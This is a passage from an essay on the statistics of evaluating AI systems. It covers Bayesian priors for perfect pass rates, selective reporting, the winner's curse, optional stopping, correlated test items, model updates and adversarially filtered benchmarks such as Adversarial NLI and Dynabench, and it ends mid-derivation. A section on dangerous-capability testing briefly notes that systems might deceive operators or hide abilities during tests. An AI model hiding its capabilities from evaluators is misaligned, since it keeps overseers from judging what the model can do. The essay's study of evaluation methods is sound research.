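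Under the uniform prior, a system that has passed all 20 items tried so far from a fixed set of 120 has a 21/121 chance of passing the whole set, and the tester can find out whether it does by running the other 100. For a fixed set of 10,000 items the chance is about 0.2%, but the tester can still run them all. For an evolving set to which people can keep adding items forever, the chance of passing every item is zero, and no amount of testing can complete the check.

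### Whether a perfect pass rate deserves some prior weight

Many people have found it absurd that no amount of experience could make a universal claim probable. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan considered 100 cases that had all gone one way, with 1,000 still to come. Laplace's approach gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. De Morgan called this "at variance with all our notions" but thought the calculation sound (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). He attributed people's stronger expectations to other things they know, such as that nature follows regular laws.

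Laplace had made a similar point about his most ridiculed example. Assuming the sun had risen on 1,826,213 consecutive days, he put the odds that it would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1 for someone who knew nothing else about it. He immediately added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what governs days and seasons.

Zabell attributes the problem to the prior. Treating every number of successes in a pool of N items as equally likely gives a perfect record an initial probability of only 1/(N + 1). In an unlimited pool that probability is zero, and Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero. One response is to accept the result, as De Morgan did when he wrote that no finite experience could justify expecting the future to match the past for ever. The other is to assign some initial probability to a pass rate of exactly 1, as Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch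 proposed in 1919. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a version of this approach in 1932.

Suppose the tester gives a 15% probability to a perfect pass rate and spreads the other 85% evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. A run of n passes is certain if the rate is perfect and has probability 1/(n + 1) otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is n + 1. After 20 passes the ratio is 21, and the tester's confidence in a perfect rate rises from 15% to about 79%. The probability that the system will pass all of the next 100 challenges rises from 16% to 82%.

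The same 20 results lead to these very different conclusions, and the choice between them depends on whether a perfect rate was a serious possibility beforehand. Zabell argues that giving the universal claim a prior of zero is not neutral, because it means being certain that the claim is false.

 

A perfect success rate is most plausible when some mechanism would produce it. A program that adds whole numbers by the standard method should get every sum right, and a few successes on varied sums are good evidence that it uses that method. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* similarly suggests that even Laplace should have given extra weight to the possibilities that the sun always rises and that it never does.

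Jilk's challenges give much less reason to expect a perfect record. Anyone can write them, they may cover almost any subject, people lose marks on every viable item, and graders make mistakes. A 15% prior that a system will never fail such a challenge therefore seems far too high, even if 15% is the right prior for the claim that the system thinks as well as a typical person.

The jump to 79% also depends on what pass rates the tester expects if the rate is not perfect. Under an even spread, a pass rate of 3% is as likely as one of 97%, which is odd for a system that has already done well on a baseline. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula, in which the likelihood ratio is n/α + 1 and a larger α puts more of the alternative's weight on high pass rates. With α = 20, the expected pass rate under the alternative is about 95%. Twenty passes then give a ratio of only 2, which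 raises confidence in a perfect rate from 15% to 26%. Most of the rise to 79% came from ruling out low pass rates that few people would have thought plausible.

For an open pool, the claim about a high share is usually the better one to test, because a finite number of results can support it and one misgraded answer won't refute it.

### Where the numbers could come from

Jilk gets his prior from a baseline test and an inspection of the system. Another source is the record of earlier evaluations. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, used about 17.7 million public test responses to choose a starting estimate m of how often a system will succeed on a benchmark new to it. They gave this estimate the weight of two observations. After s successes in n trials, the predicted chance of success is

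(2m + s) / (2 + n)

If m is 0.5, this is Laplace's rule. The starting estimate soon loses its influence. After the same 31 results, testers who started at 0.1 and 0.9 would have estimates less than 0.05 apart. Across 79 system-benchmark pairs, starting from an estimate based on past records gave predictions no better on average than starting at 0.5. Giving the estimate from past records the weight of 32 observations made the predictions clearly worse. A weak prior therefore seems a sensible default for pass rates.

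Results from an older version of the same model may be a better guide to a new version than other systems' results. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the older version's results as the prior for the newer one, but tests the idea only on simulated models. The risk is that the two versions differ in exactly what the test is meant to measure.

The two pass probabilities are harder to get, especially the one for systems that fall short. An obvious approach is to give the same items to systems whose level is already known. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, did this with six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, all since superseded. They chose 50 questions that some but no more than half of a group of recent models could answer, and reworded them to make memorised answers less useful. The six models answered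 every question ten times each, which gave a measured pass probability for each model on each question. Their overall success rates ranged from 14% to 82%.

The six models divide the ability scale into seven intervals: below the weakest, between each pair of neighbours, and above the strongest. To place a new model, the method first gives each interval a prior proportional to its width. It then assumes that a model in an interval has a chance of answering a question correctly equal to the average for the models at the interval's two ends. If one neighbour gets a question right 40% of the time and the other 80%, a model between them should get it right 60% of the time. The method multiplies these chances across all the questions, and then by the prior, to get a probability for each interval.

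With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, it still gave every tested model's most likely interval a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the probability of DeepSeek-R1's most likely interval fell below 50%. The method can also separate models with equal scores, because it accounts for which questions each one got right. It ranked two models differently even though both scored 65% on the 20 questions.

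These placements are definite, but it is less clear that they are correct, because Xiao and colleagues compared them with ordinary summary scores and not with an independent measure of ability. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the questions are independent. They accept that this assumption can fail when questions resemble one another, and the resulting probabilities will then be too extreme.

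A tester using Jilk's protocol could borrow the central idea by giving each new challenge both to a sample of people and to several systems that plainly fall short of people. The share of these systems that pass would be only a rough estimate of the 0.5 in the running example, because a new system might fall short in a way that none of the older ones did.

### When observers come to agree

Observers who accept the same pass probabilities but start from different priors will eventually move towards each other. Suppose one starts at 1% and another at 50%, and both use the ratio of 1.9. After five passes they are at 20% and 96%, which is further apart than when they began. After ten they are at 86% and 99.8%, and after 15 both are above 99%. No result changes the confidence of an observer who starts at exactly 0% or 100%.

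QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains a more general result, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Two observers' forecasts of all future results will merge as they watch the same data. The main condition is that neither observer rules out anything the other considers possible. Bayesians often cite such results when critics complain that priors are subjective.

Observers can come to agree about future results and still disagree about what explains them. Suppose a system passes 95% of challenges if it has the general ability or if its developers trained it heavily on the format, and 50% otherwise. Two observers both start by giving general ability a probability of 15%, but the first gives heavy training 5% and the second gives it 45%. As passes accumulate, both rule out theaseline 50% system and expect a pass about 95% of the time. The first ends up about 75% confident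 in general ability and the second about 25%, because the two remaining explanations predict the same pass rate.

These observers started in full agreement and came to disagree after seeing the same evidence. Loh and Phelan (2016) prove that this can happen when the model needed to explain the data contains more information than the data do, and that the disagreement can last forever and grow with more data. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, reaches a similar conclusion for people who disagree about how biased their information is. More passes of the same kind will not settle such a dispute. The observers need a challenge on which the two explanations predict different results, such as one in a format that the developers could not have trained for.

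## What the simple calculation assumes

Five passes raised the tester's confidence from 15% to 81% because each pass multiplied the odds by 1.9. That multiplication is correct only if nobody picks the challenges for their results and the tester hears about all of them. The challenges must also be unrelated except through the system's ability, and the system must stay the same throughout. Real testing often breaks these conditions, sometimes badly enough to reverse the conclusion.

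### Items chosen because the system failed them

Suppose a challenger has 1,000 items that all meet Jilk's admission rules, and a system answers 95% of them correctly and fails the other 50. If the challenger publishes only those 50 as a test, the system scores zero. Jilk's rules don't prevent this, because each item is fair on its own and the fault is in how the challenger chose the set.

A typical person would also score zero on a test made only of the items they got wrong. Someone who scores 85% on the 1,000 items gets about 150 wrong. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to that person's, it would get about 95% of those 150 right. So choosing items this way can make either the system or the person look hopeless, even if every item in the pool is fair.

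Selection on outcome means keeping or reporting an item because of how the tested system answered it. In the running example, an ordinary failure is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. But a challenger who searches 1,000 items for a failure will almost certainly find one in either case. The likelihood ratio for "the challenger found a failure" is therefore about 1, and the tester's confidence in the claim should stay at 15%. If the tester treats the failure as an ordinary result, that confidence will drop to under 2%.

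Developers can do the same thing in reverse. If a company runs ten challenges and announces only that its system passed five, a reader who assumes there were no others would raise their confidence in the claim from 15% to 81%. But a system that passes half of all challenges has a 62% chance of passing at least five out of ten, and a system that fits the claim is almost certain to. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.6, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 22%.

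Running the selected items again helps in some cases. If the 50 failures were random and the system has a 95% chance of getting each item right on another try, it will get about 47 or 48 of them right. If it fails those items every time, it will score zero again, and that score still won't measure its performance on the other 950.

Selected failures can still be useful. If 30 of the 50 involve reading a clock face, the system may have a real gap, which matters if the claim covers every area of thinking. But people who search through failures can usually find some pattern, so the challenger should test this one on new clock items, written without looking at the system's answers. If people average 85% on those items and the system gets 40%, that is good evidence that the system is weak at reading clocks.

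Evaluators can avoid selection on outcome by fixing the set of items before anyone sees how the system answers them, and then publishing the results for all of them.

### When the choice of items can be ignored

Some choices that look just as suspicious do no harm. In adaptive testing, for example, the choice of each item depends on the system's earlier answers. The calculation still works, because the tester has already recorded everything that the choice depended on. For each new item,

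P(item chosen, result | claim) = P(item chosen | earlier answers) × P(result | item, claim)

The same equation holds if the claim is false, with the same first factor on the right. Dividing one equation by the other cancels that factor and leaves the ordinary likelihood ratio for the item. Suppose the procedure responds to a pass by choosing a harder item, which a system passes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Passing that item multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, as it would if the tester had picked the item at random. These odds would not mislead the tester, although the percentage of right answers would, because better systems get harder items.

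Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian may ignore the reason data are missing. Here, the missing data are the system's answers to items it never took. First, the answers must be "missing at random". Despite the name, this allows the choice of items to depend on the answers the tester has, but not, beyond that, on the answers the tester lacks. Second, anything else that affects the choice must carry no information of its own about the system's ability. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the reason always gives correct inferences.

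Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, applied this framework to educational tests, including adaptive tests, tests with time limits, tests with skipped questions and exams that let candidates choose their questions. Adaptive testing meets the first condition. Letting candidates choose usually doesn't, because they tend to pick the questions they expect to answer well and would probably have done worse on the others. Liu and Wang's *Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items* therefore models the choice together with the answers. A similar problem arises when a company decides which test results to publish, except that the company chooses after seeing the results.

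The simple calculation can also go wrong when a tester chooses challenges using information that isn't in the recorded answers. Suppose an engineer tells the tester that a system is weak at geometry, and the tester sends it only geometry challenges. The results are genuine, but the tester has to account for the tip, for example by using the pass probabilities for geometry and limiting the conclusion to that subject.

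Anyone who knows the rule for selecting results can correct for it. Suppose a challenger publishes every failure but only one pass in ten, chosen at random. If the claim is true, published failures make up 5% of all results and published passes make up 9.5%, so about 34% of the published results are failures. If the claim is false, the figure is about 91%. A published failure then has a ratio of 0.38 instead of 0.1, and a published pass has a ratio of 7.2 instead of 1.9. Published passes count for more because the challenger withholds most passes. However, few people who select results this way disclose their rule.

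### The winner's curse

Developers can mislead themselves by selecting on outcome even when they publish everything they intend to use. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for the same model on 100 items and keeps the best, and the model would get 80% of all such items right with any of the prompts. Chance typically moves each score by about 4 points, so if the errors are unrelated, the winning prompt will score about 87% on average. On new items it will fall back to 80%. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it occurs because the top score probably reflects good luck as well as merit.

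Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They tested all 176 combinations of eleven open-weight models, two subjects (mathematics and law), two methods of searching for better prompts and four search budgets. For each combination, the search produced a shortlist of candidate prompts. The usual practice is to score the whole shortlist on one set of items and report the highest score.

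The proposed alternative, SIREN, freezes the shortlist and then splits a separate set of items in two. Scores on one half determine how much weight each candidate gets, and scores on the other half are used for the evaluation. SIREN repeats this over ten different splits and averages the results. Compared with a reference value computed from many more splits, the usual practice overestimated performance by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points. The usual practice agreed with the reference in 109 of 176 cases about whether the tuned model beat the same model with its default prompt, and SIREN agreed in 167.

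This comparison favors SIREN because the reference weights the candidates the same way SIREN does. At the setting used, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to an average over the shortlist. A developer would normally deploy the best candidate, whose true performance may be higher than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps reflect both estimation error and differences between the reporting rules.

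The same results allow a cleaner comparison between two methods that both pick a single winner. One picks the winner and scores it on the same items. The other picks it on half the items and scores it on the other half, averaging over ten splits. The first method gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher in each of the four pairings of subject and search method. Some of that gap may arise because half the items are a poorer guide to the best candidate than the full set. An error of that size hardly matters when one system leads by ten points, but it could change which system comes out ahead when scores are close.

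Developers can avoid the winner's curse by scoring the winner on items that were not used to choose it. An evolving set makes this easy because items written after the choice could not have influenced it.

### Stopping when the result looks right

A challenger who keeps going until the system fails will probably find a failure, even in a very good system. At a pass rate of 95%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 challenges is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The harm this does depends almost entirely on what the challenger reports. The table shows the tester's confidence after the first failure, starting from 15%. The last column is for a tester who hears only about the failure and treats it as a single ordinary result.

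| First failure | Every result reported | Only the failure reported |
|---|---|---|
| On the 1st challenge | 2% | 2% |
| On the 5th | 19% | 2% |
| On the 10th | 85% | 2% |
| On the 20th | over 99.9% | 2% |

If every result is reported, the stubborn challenger helps the system's case, because a failure that took 20 attempts to find comes with 19 passes. The decision to stop doesn't affect the calculation. If the claim is true, the probability of 19 passes followed by a failure is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, whether the challenger planned 20 challenges from the start or stopped at the first failure.

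If the challenger reports only the failure, a tester who knows about the method can partly correct for the unreported tries. If the challenger was willing to try up to 20 times, the probability of finding a failure is 0.64 when the claim is true and almost 1 when it is false, so confidence in the claim should fall from 15% to about 10%.

Traditional significance tests are much more sensitive to when researchers stop collecting data. Such a test rejects a hypothesis when the data would be surprising if the hypothesis were true, and researchers usually set the threshold so that they wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time. But that rate applies to a single test. In *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, Sanborn and Hills (2013) show that if researchers test repeatedly as data come in and stop at the first rejection, the rate of false rejections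 rises to 14% after five tests and 25% after 20, and approaches 100% if they keep testing indefinitely.

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, argued that Bayesians don't have this problem. In his simulation, a coin toss decided whether the data came from a world with no effect or one with an effect of a known size. He ran 20,000 experiments for each world and picked out those that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect. Of these, 3,072 came from the world with no effect and 858 from the other, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which is close to the stated odds. He then let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations. Many more experiments now ended with odds near 10 to 1, but the stated odds still matched the true proportions.

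There is also a limit to how much a tester can gain by choosing when to stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains this in terms of betting. Someone who bets against a true hypothesis at fair odds is unlikely ever to win much. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the exact result, known as Ville's inequality. If a hypothesis is true, the chance that the evidence against it ever reaches a factor of c is at most 1/c, whatever the stopping rule. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that likelihood ratios are evidence of this kind, which includes those in the running example.

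Suppose a promoter tests a system whose true pass rate is only 50%, and plans to stop once the combined ratio reaches 20, which would raise confidence from 15% to 78%. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching that ratio is at most 5%, and the actual chance is about 4%. Now suppose a hostile challenger tests a system whose true pass rate is 95%, hoping to push the ratio down to 1/20. The chance of success is again at most 5%, and the actual chance is about 2%.

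de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, replied that such reassurance depends on the prior. Rouder drew the true effects in his simulations from the same prior that he used to analyse the data. A prior chosen for convenience may describe effects that nobody expects. One popular default, applied to a fertiliser trial, would give odds of about one in twenty that corn which normally grows to 2 metres will reach 8 metres or more.

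They therefore repeated the exercise with a default prior but a single fixed, fairly modest effect. With a fixed number of observations, the stated odds were slightly off. When the experiments could stop early, the odds at stopping were on average much too high. They concluded that only someone whose prior closely matches their real beliefs can fully ignore the stopping rule. The journal version has a softer title, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2020).

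The two sides largely answer different questions. Rouder asks whether the odds are right on average over all the effects the prior allows, while de Heide and Grünwald ask whether they are roughly right for a particular plausible effect. The second question is more relevant to testing a particular AI system, because the pass rates in these calculations are usually rough guesses.

The running example allows only two pass rates, 0.95 and 0.5, and shows how much a bad guess can matter. Suppose the system really passes 80% of the time, which is below the claimed rate but matches neither assumed rate. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 1.9 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1, so passes outweigh failures in the long run whenever the true rate is above about 78%. A promoter who can go on testing is therefore certain to reach a ratio of 20 eventually. A hostile challenger who stops when the ratio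 falls to 1/20 will succeed about three times in four. Both could report every result honestly, yet a tester who used only the two assumed rates would give the claim a probability of 78% after the promoter's results and under 1% after the challenger's.

If both sides had agreed on 20 challenges in advance, the typical result would have been 16 passes and four failures, which gives 34%. Fixing the number of challenges reduces the error, but 34% is still too high for a system that falls short. It would be better to also allow for pass rates such as 0.7 and 0.8, because a long record of 80% passes would then lead to the right answer.

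### Challenges that resemble one another

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, if the tester knew whether the claim was true, the result of one challenge wouldn't help to predict the next. Suppose one author writes five challenges that all involve working out where objects are in a sketch of a room. A system that can do the first can probably do the rest, even if it does badly on other kinds of challenge. If the five results always agree, five passes are no stronger evidence than one, and they raise confidence from 15% to only 25%.

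A tester will rarely know whether challenges overlap this much. The table gives the confidence after five passes for different probabilities that the five challenges are effectively the same. If they are not, they are assumed to be independent.

| Chance that the five are really one | Confidence after five passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 25% |

Even a 10% chance of overlap removes a good part of the increase. A system that passes half of all challenges has only a 3% chance of passing five independent ones, so even a small chance of overlap soon becomes the most likely way for a weak system to pass all five. Overlap also weakens the evidence from failures. Five independent failures would divide the odds by 100,000, but five versions of the same failure would divide them by only ten.

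Items can also be linked because someone takes them on the same occasion. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing*, studied a reading programme in Mississippi in which a computer removed words from an article and students chose the missing word from four options. They analysed 25 students in detail, looking for links from a student having a good or bad day and from a student who understood an article doing better on every question about it. They found strong evidence of both for almost all the students. With an AI system, a wrong setting or a badly formatted prompt can affect every item in a session.

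A standard formula from survey statistics shows the cost. If n items come in groups of m, and the results within a group have correlation r, they carry about as much information about the average score as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent items. With 100 items in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 33.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for leaderboards that update after every run. The tester first divides the benchmark into blocks. One block might hold all the turns of one conversation. Items within a block may depend on one another in any way, because the method uses only the block's average, but different blocks must be independent within each run. The method ranks one model above another only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of ever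 publishing a false ranking, across all pairs and updates, below a chosen limit. It leaves the other pairs unranked.

Such caution doesn't always require many runs. In nine of 20 single runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the order of the ten models differed from their order over 20 runs, always because of three closely matched models. Yet after two runs the method had settled the order of 41 of the 45 pairs. These rankings apply only to the items in the benchmark, so they don't show which model would do better on new ones.

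Gao and colleagues also warn that a table of finished scores can't prove that the results were independent. Runs with different random seeds may still share a cache, a server fault or quirks in an automatic grader. Gao and colleagues recommend treating the whole run as one block when nobody can justify treating the blocks as independent.

For Jilk's protocol, the natural block is all the challenges one author writes on one skill. Five passes on challenges from five authors with different backgrounds, each testing a different skill, might come close to justifying 81%. But if all five authors learned what a challenge looks like from the same published examples, their challenges may still overlap more than they seem to.

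### When the system changes

Jilk's rule that every challenge must go to the same system is hard to follow with commercial models, so testers need a way to keep using old results but give them less weight.

One simple method is to estimate the probability s that a new version has kept whatever made the claim true or false of the old one. If it has not, the tester falls back on a fresh prior:

starting confidence = s × old confidence + (1 − s) × fresh prior

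If the old version had reached 81% and the fresh prior is 15%, the new version starts at 68% when s is 0.8 and at 48% when s is 0.5. The value of s also caps the starting point. When s is 0.8, the new version would start at only 83% even if the old one had reached 100%. The tester has to judge s from how much the developer changed, and could refine that judgment by giving both versions some of the same challenges.

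Wang and colleagues discount old results more gradually. In their model, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a student's ability and the item's difficulty, and the ability changes between tests:

ability now = ability at the last test + expected growth + random change

The expected growth slows as ability rises, and stops accumulating after a gap of 14 days, since a student on holiday may not be reading. The random change can raise or lower ability, and its variance is proportional to the time since the last test. At its estimated size, a student with an 80% chance of getting an item right would typically have between a 79% and 81% chance a day later. After 100 days the range would be 68% to 88%, before allowing for growth.

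How much weight old results deserve depends on how much the student's ability may have changed since the test. Suppose an old test and a new one are equally precise, each with a standard error of 0.3 on the model's ability scale. If the student takes the second test straight after the first, each should count for half. If the student takes it 100 days later, the new test should count for about 84%.

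Relying too heavily on old results makes estimates less accurate. The company that ran the reading programme used a method that relied heavily on each student's earlier results. That method's average squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.085 for the new model when both used only the data available at the time. The comparison favoured the new model, though, because error was measured against that model's own estimates from the full data.

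Elapsed time is a poor guide to how much an AI system's abilities have changed. They may stay the same for a year if the model and its settings are fixed, then change a great deal overnight with a new version. A tester who borrows this approach should make the extra uncertainty depend on the size of the update. The growth term also needs care, because an update can make some abilities worse even though developers aim to improve their models.

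Old results carry over differently when the claim is that a system can do something dangerous, such as deceiving its operators or carrying out research on its own, because one genuine success is enough to establish the claim. Selection on outcome is then much less of a problem. If a system completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, reporting only that attempt exaggerates the system's reliability but not what it can do.

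*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of a suite of such tests. The model orders the tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and takes the most severe danger found so far as a lower limit on what the system can do. When a more capable system arrives, the model assumes that all the old results still hold, so the only old tests that can add anything are those for dangers that were beyond the previous system. When testers add new tests, they can ignore any that aim below the highest level already found, and the model treats the rest as independent of the old tests at the same level. The estimate of danger can therefore never fall.

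A low estimate may mean only that the tests are poor. If the tests detect danger at a steady rate k per unit of severity, the chance of finding nothing across a severity range of length L is e^(−kL). In one of the paper's illustrations, the authorities want to know whether a system has passed level 5, and its true level is 10. If k is 0.5 throughout, the chance that the tests find nothing above level 5 is about 8%. If k drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built good tests for the worst dangers, that chance rises to about 41%.

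Assuming that old results persist is a sensible precaution, but it may be wrong. A developer may have removed an ability from the new version, or the new version may hide it during tests, a possibility that Bova and colleagues list among the barriers to good testing. They also mention an alternative rule under which a new version retakes the tests that the old one should have triggered but did not. The independence of new tests is doubtful for the same reason as that of challenges. Two tests that each catch a danger half the time will both miss it 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if the same team built both with the same blind spot.

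## Pools built from a system's failures

Some test builders deliberately collect only items that a current model gets wrong, although this makes that model's score on them meaningless. They then train or test newer models on the pool, add items that those models get wrong, and repeat the cycle. This is called adversarial collection when people or programs write the new items, and adversarial filtering when the builders run a model through existing items and keep the ones it fails.

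Evaluators build pools from a system's failures to keep a test hard as models improve. Because the failures came from an older model, nobody chose the items for how a newer model would answer them. The newer model's score might therefore be a fair measure, depending on whether the two models make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early example. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Paid writers received a passage and one of these labels, and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. They saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Two other people checked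 each statement the model got wrong, and a third settled disagreements.

The test sets contained only confirmed errors, while the training data also included statements the model had labelled correctly. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on everything collected so far and had the writers try to make it fail. They hoped this would give the field a "moving post" instead of a fixed test that soon saturates.

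Fooling the models got harder. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of the statements written in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

But which model scored higher depended on which one the writers had tried to fool. They targeted BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in the second. Both are language models from before the chatbot era. After training on similar data, including the first round's, RoBERTa beat BERT by 68.7% to 44.2% on the first round's test. On the second round's test, BERT won by 32.6% to 19.3%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so RoBERTa did much worse than chance on items chosen because models like it had failed them. On SNLI, an ordinary set of the same kind, RoBERTa led by 92.8% to 91.3%.

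Researchers at Facebook and several universities turned this method into a public website, which Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Dynabench*. It began with four tasks: language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Confirmed model errors made up 33% to 44% of the examples on each task. In the hate speech project, the last of four successive models scored 94% on a separate diagnostic test, so what it had learned from the attacks was useful beyond the pool. But an Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for an SNLI item.

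MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, later took over the website, which by then had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. It planned to use the site to compare datasets and ways to improve them, as well as models. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* lists adversarial collection among the working group's approaches, but the project is now much broader than a contest between people and models.

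### Why related models suffer most

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) systematically studied the effect of filtering on rankings. The models are now outdated, but the experiment remains useful because it used each of 18 models in turn to filter four existing datasets, two on language inference and two on common sense, and then tested all 18 on the remaining items.

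The filtering method, AFLite, works in four steps:

1. Give the filter model some training on the task, and record the numbers it uses internally to represent each item.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Remove every test item that more than a set share of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat until a round removes few further items.

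The tested models were trained separately, so a tested model and a filter might share only their pretrained base, the general language model both started from.

Stronger filters left harder items. On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed a lot depending on the filter. A model that shared its pretrained base with the filter typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

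Suppose two models and the filter each get 80% of a pool right. The filter also gets half of the first model's mistakes wrong, while the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. On the items that the filter fails, the first model scores 50% and the second scores 80%. The models are therefore 30 points apart on the filtered pool, although they score the same on the full pool.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that chance can explain some of the reshuffling. When every model is close to guessing, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places in the rankings. But chance doesn't explain why the models related to the filter kept falling.

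Filtering also favoured items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each item in the two inference datasets, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed about the items that remained. Some of those items may be hard, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Combining several filter models might make the test fairer to each of them, but it would not remove this problem, because it occurred with every filter model.

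### Filters made from recent models

Newer work suggests that the effect depends heavily on how many models filter the questions and how closely they are related to the models being tested. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) examines tests built by having a panel of models vote on each question. Suppose the panel has four models, and a question stays only if fewer than half of them solve it. If exactly one of the first three solves a question, the question is dropped if the fourth also solves it and kept if not. The fourth model's vote can therefore remove only questions that model solved. Li proves that a panel member can never score higher on the resulting test than it would have if an outside model had taken its place, as long as the answers that count as votes are also the ones scored.

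On BigCodeBench, a programming test, this penalty persisted when the panel members answered differently worded prompts. When one model family held half the panel's seats, its other members also did slightly worse. On the older questions kept in MMLU-Pro, the ranking of models changed more than chance or difficulty would explain, but mainly among models that scored close to guessing and among descendants of Llama 2, whose family held half the votes. Li established no reversal between the filter models and models not derived from them. These changes were much milder than the reshuffling in 2021.

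*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of how safely models handle medical conversations in Japanese, used models from five families as filters, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper compares 15 models from these families with three models from other families and attributes the difference in scores to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. Three models are too few to separate the effect of strength from that of bias. The comparison also relies on the assumption that bias would raise the filtering families' scores, whereas in Phang's experiment it lowered them. A strong family could therefore lose points because of the filter and still score higher than the others.

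A filter can also fail to do what its builders wanted. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38.3% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 25% for guessing. Wrong options often name the wrong authority or state a rule that no law contains, so a model that knows the law can sometimes spot the right option without the question. Ovcharov therefore showed Haiku only the options for each question, eight times in random order, and dropped the question if Haiku was right at least five times.

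This left 8,128 questions. Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Of 18 models not used in the filtering, four still scored well above chance after a correction for favourite answer positions, and the other 14 scored within about 3 percentage points of chance. The filter worked for most models but not for some of the strongest, which are usually the ones people most want to compare. It failed on those because of a difference in ability, whereas the penalties in Phang's and Li's work come from shared mistakes.

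Programs can also write the items. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes software that generates questions to bring out bias in language models and keeps those that score above a threshold. The ranking of leading models barely changed as the threshold rose from 1.25 to 3. This suggests that the strictness of the selection has little effect on rankings, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of which models do the selecting, which had upset the rankings in 2021.

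### Whether more rounds help

Dynabench's founders hoped that repeated rounds would keep making models better. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether that hope is justified in principle. In their model, each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier that gets at most a share ε of the current pool wrong.
2. People find all the items in the whole population that this classifier gets wrong.
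3. The next pool mixes the starting pool with the errors of every classifier so far, in equal parts.

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each item, and the measure of success is how often the majority is wrong across the whole population. The model rests on two favorable assumptions, that people can find every error and that a perfect classifier exists.

Three rounds help considerably. The vote of three classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them are, so it is enough to limit the overlap between their errors. If the starting pool is representative of the population, the first classifier gets at most ε of all items wrong. Its errors make up half of the second pool, and the second classifier may get at most ε of that pool wrong, so it gets at most 2ε of the first one's errors wrong. The two therefore share errors on at most 2ε × ε, or 2ε², of all items.

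The third pool has three equal parts, so the third classifier can get at most 3ε of each earlier classifier's errors wrong. It shares at most 3ε² with the first. It shares at most 6ε² with the second, which may get up to 2ε of the population wrong. Adding the three overlaps gives

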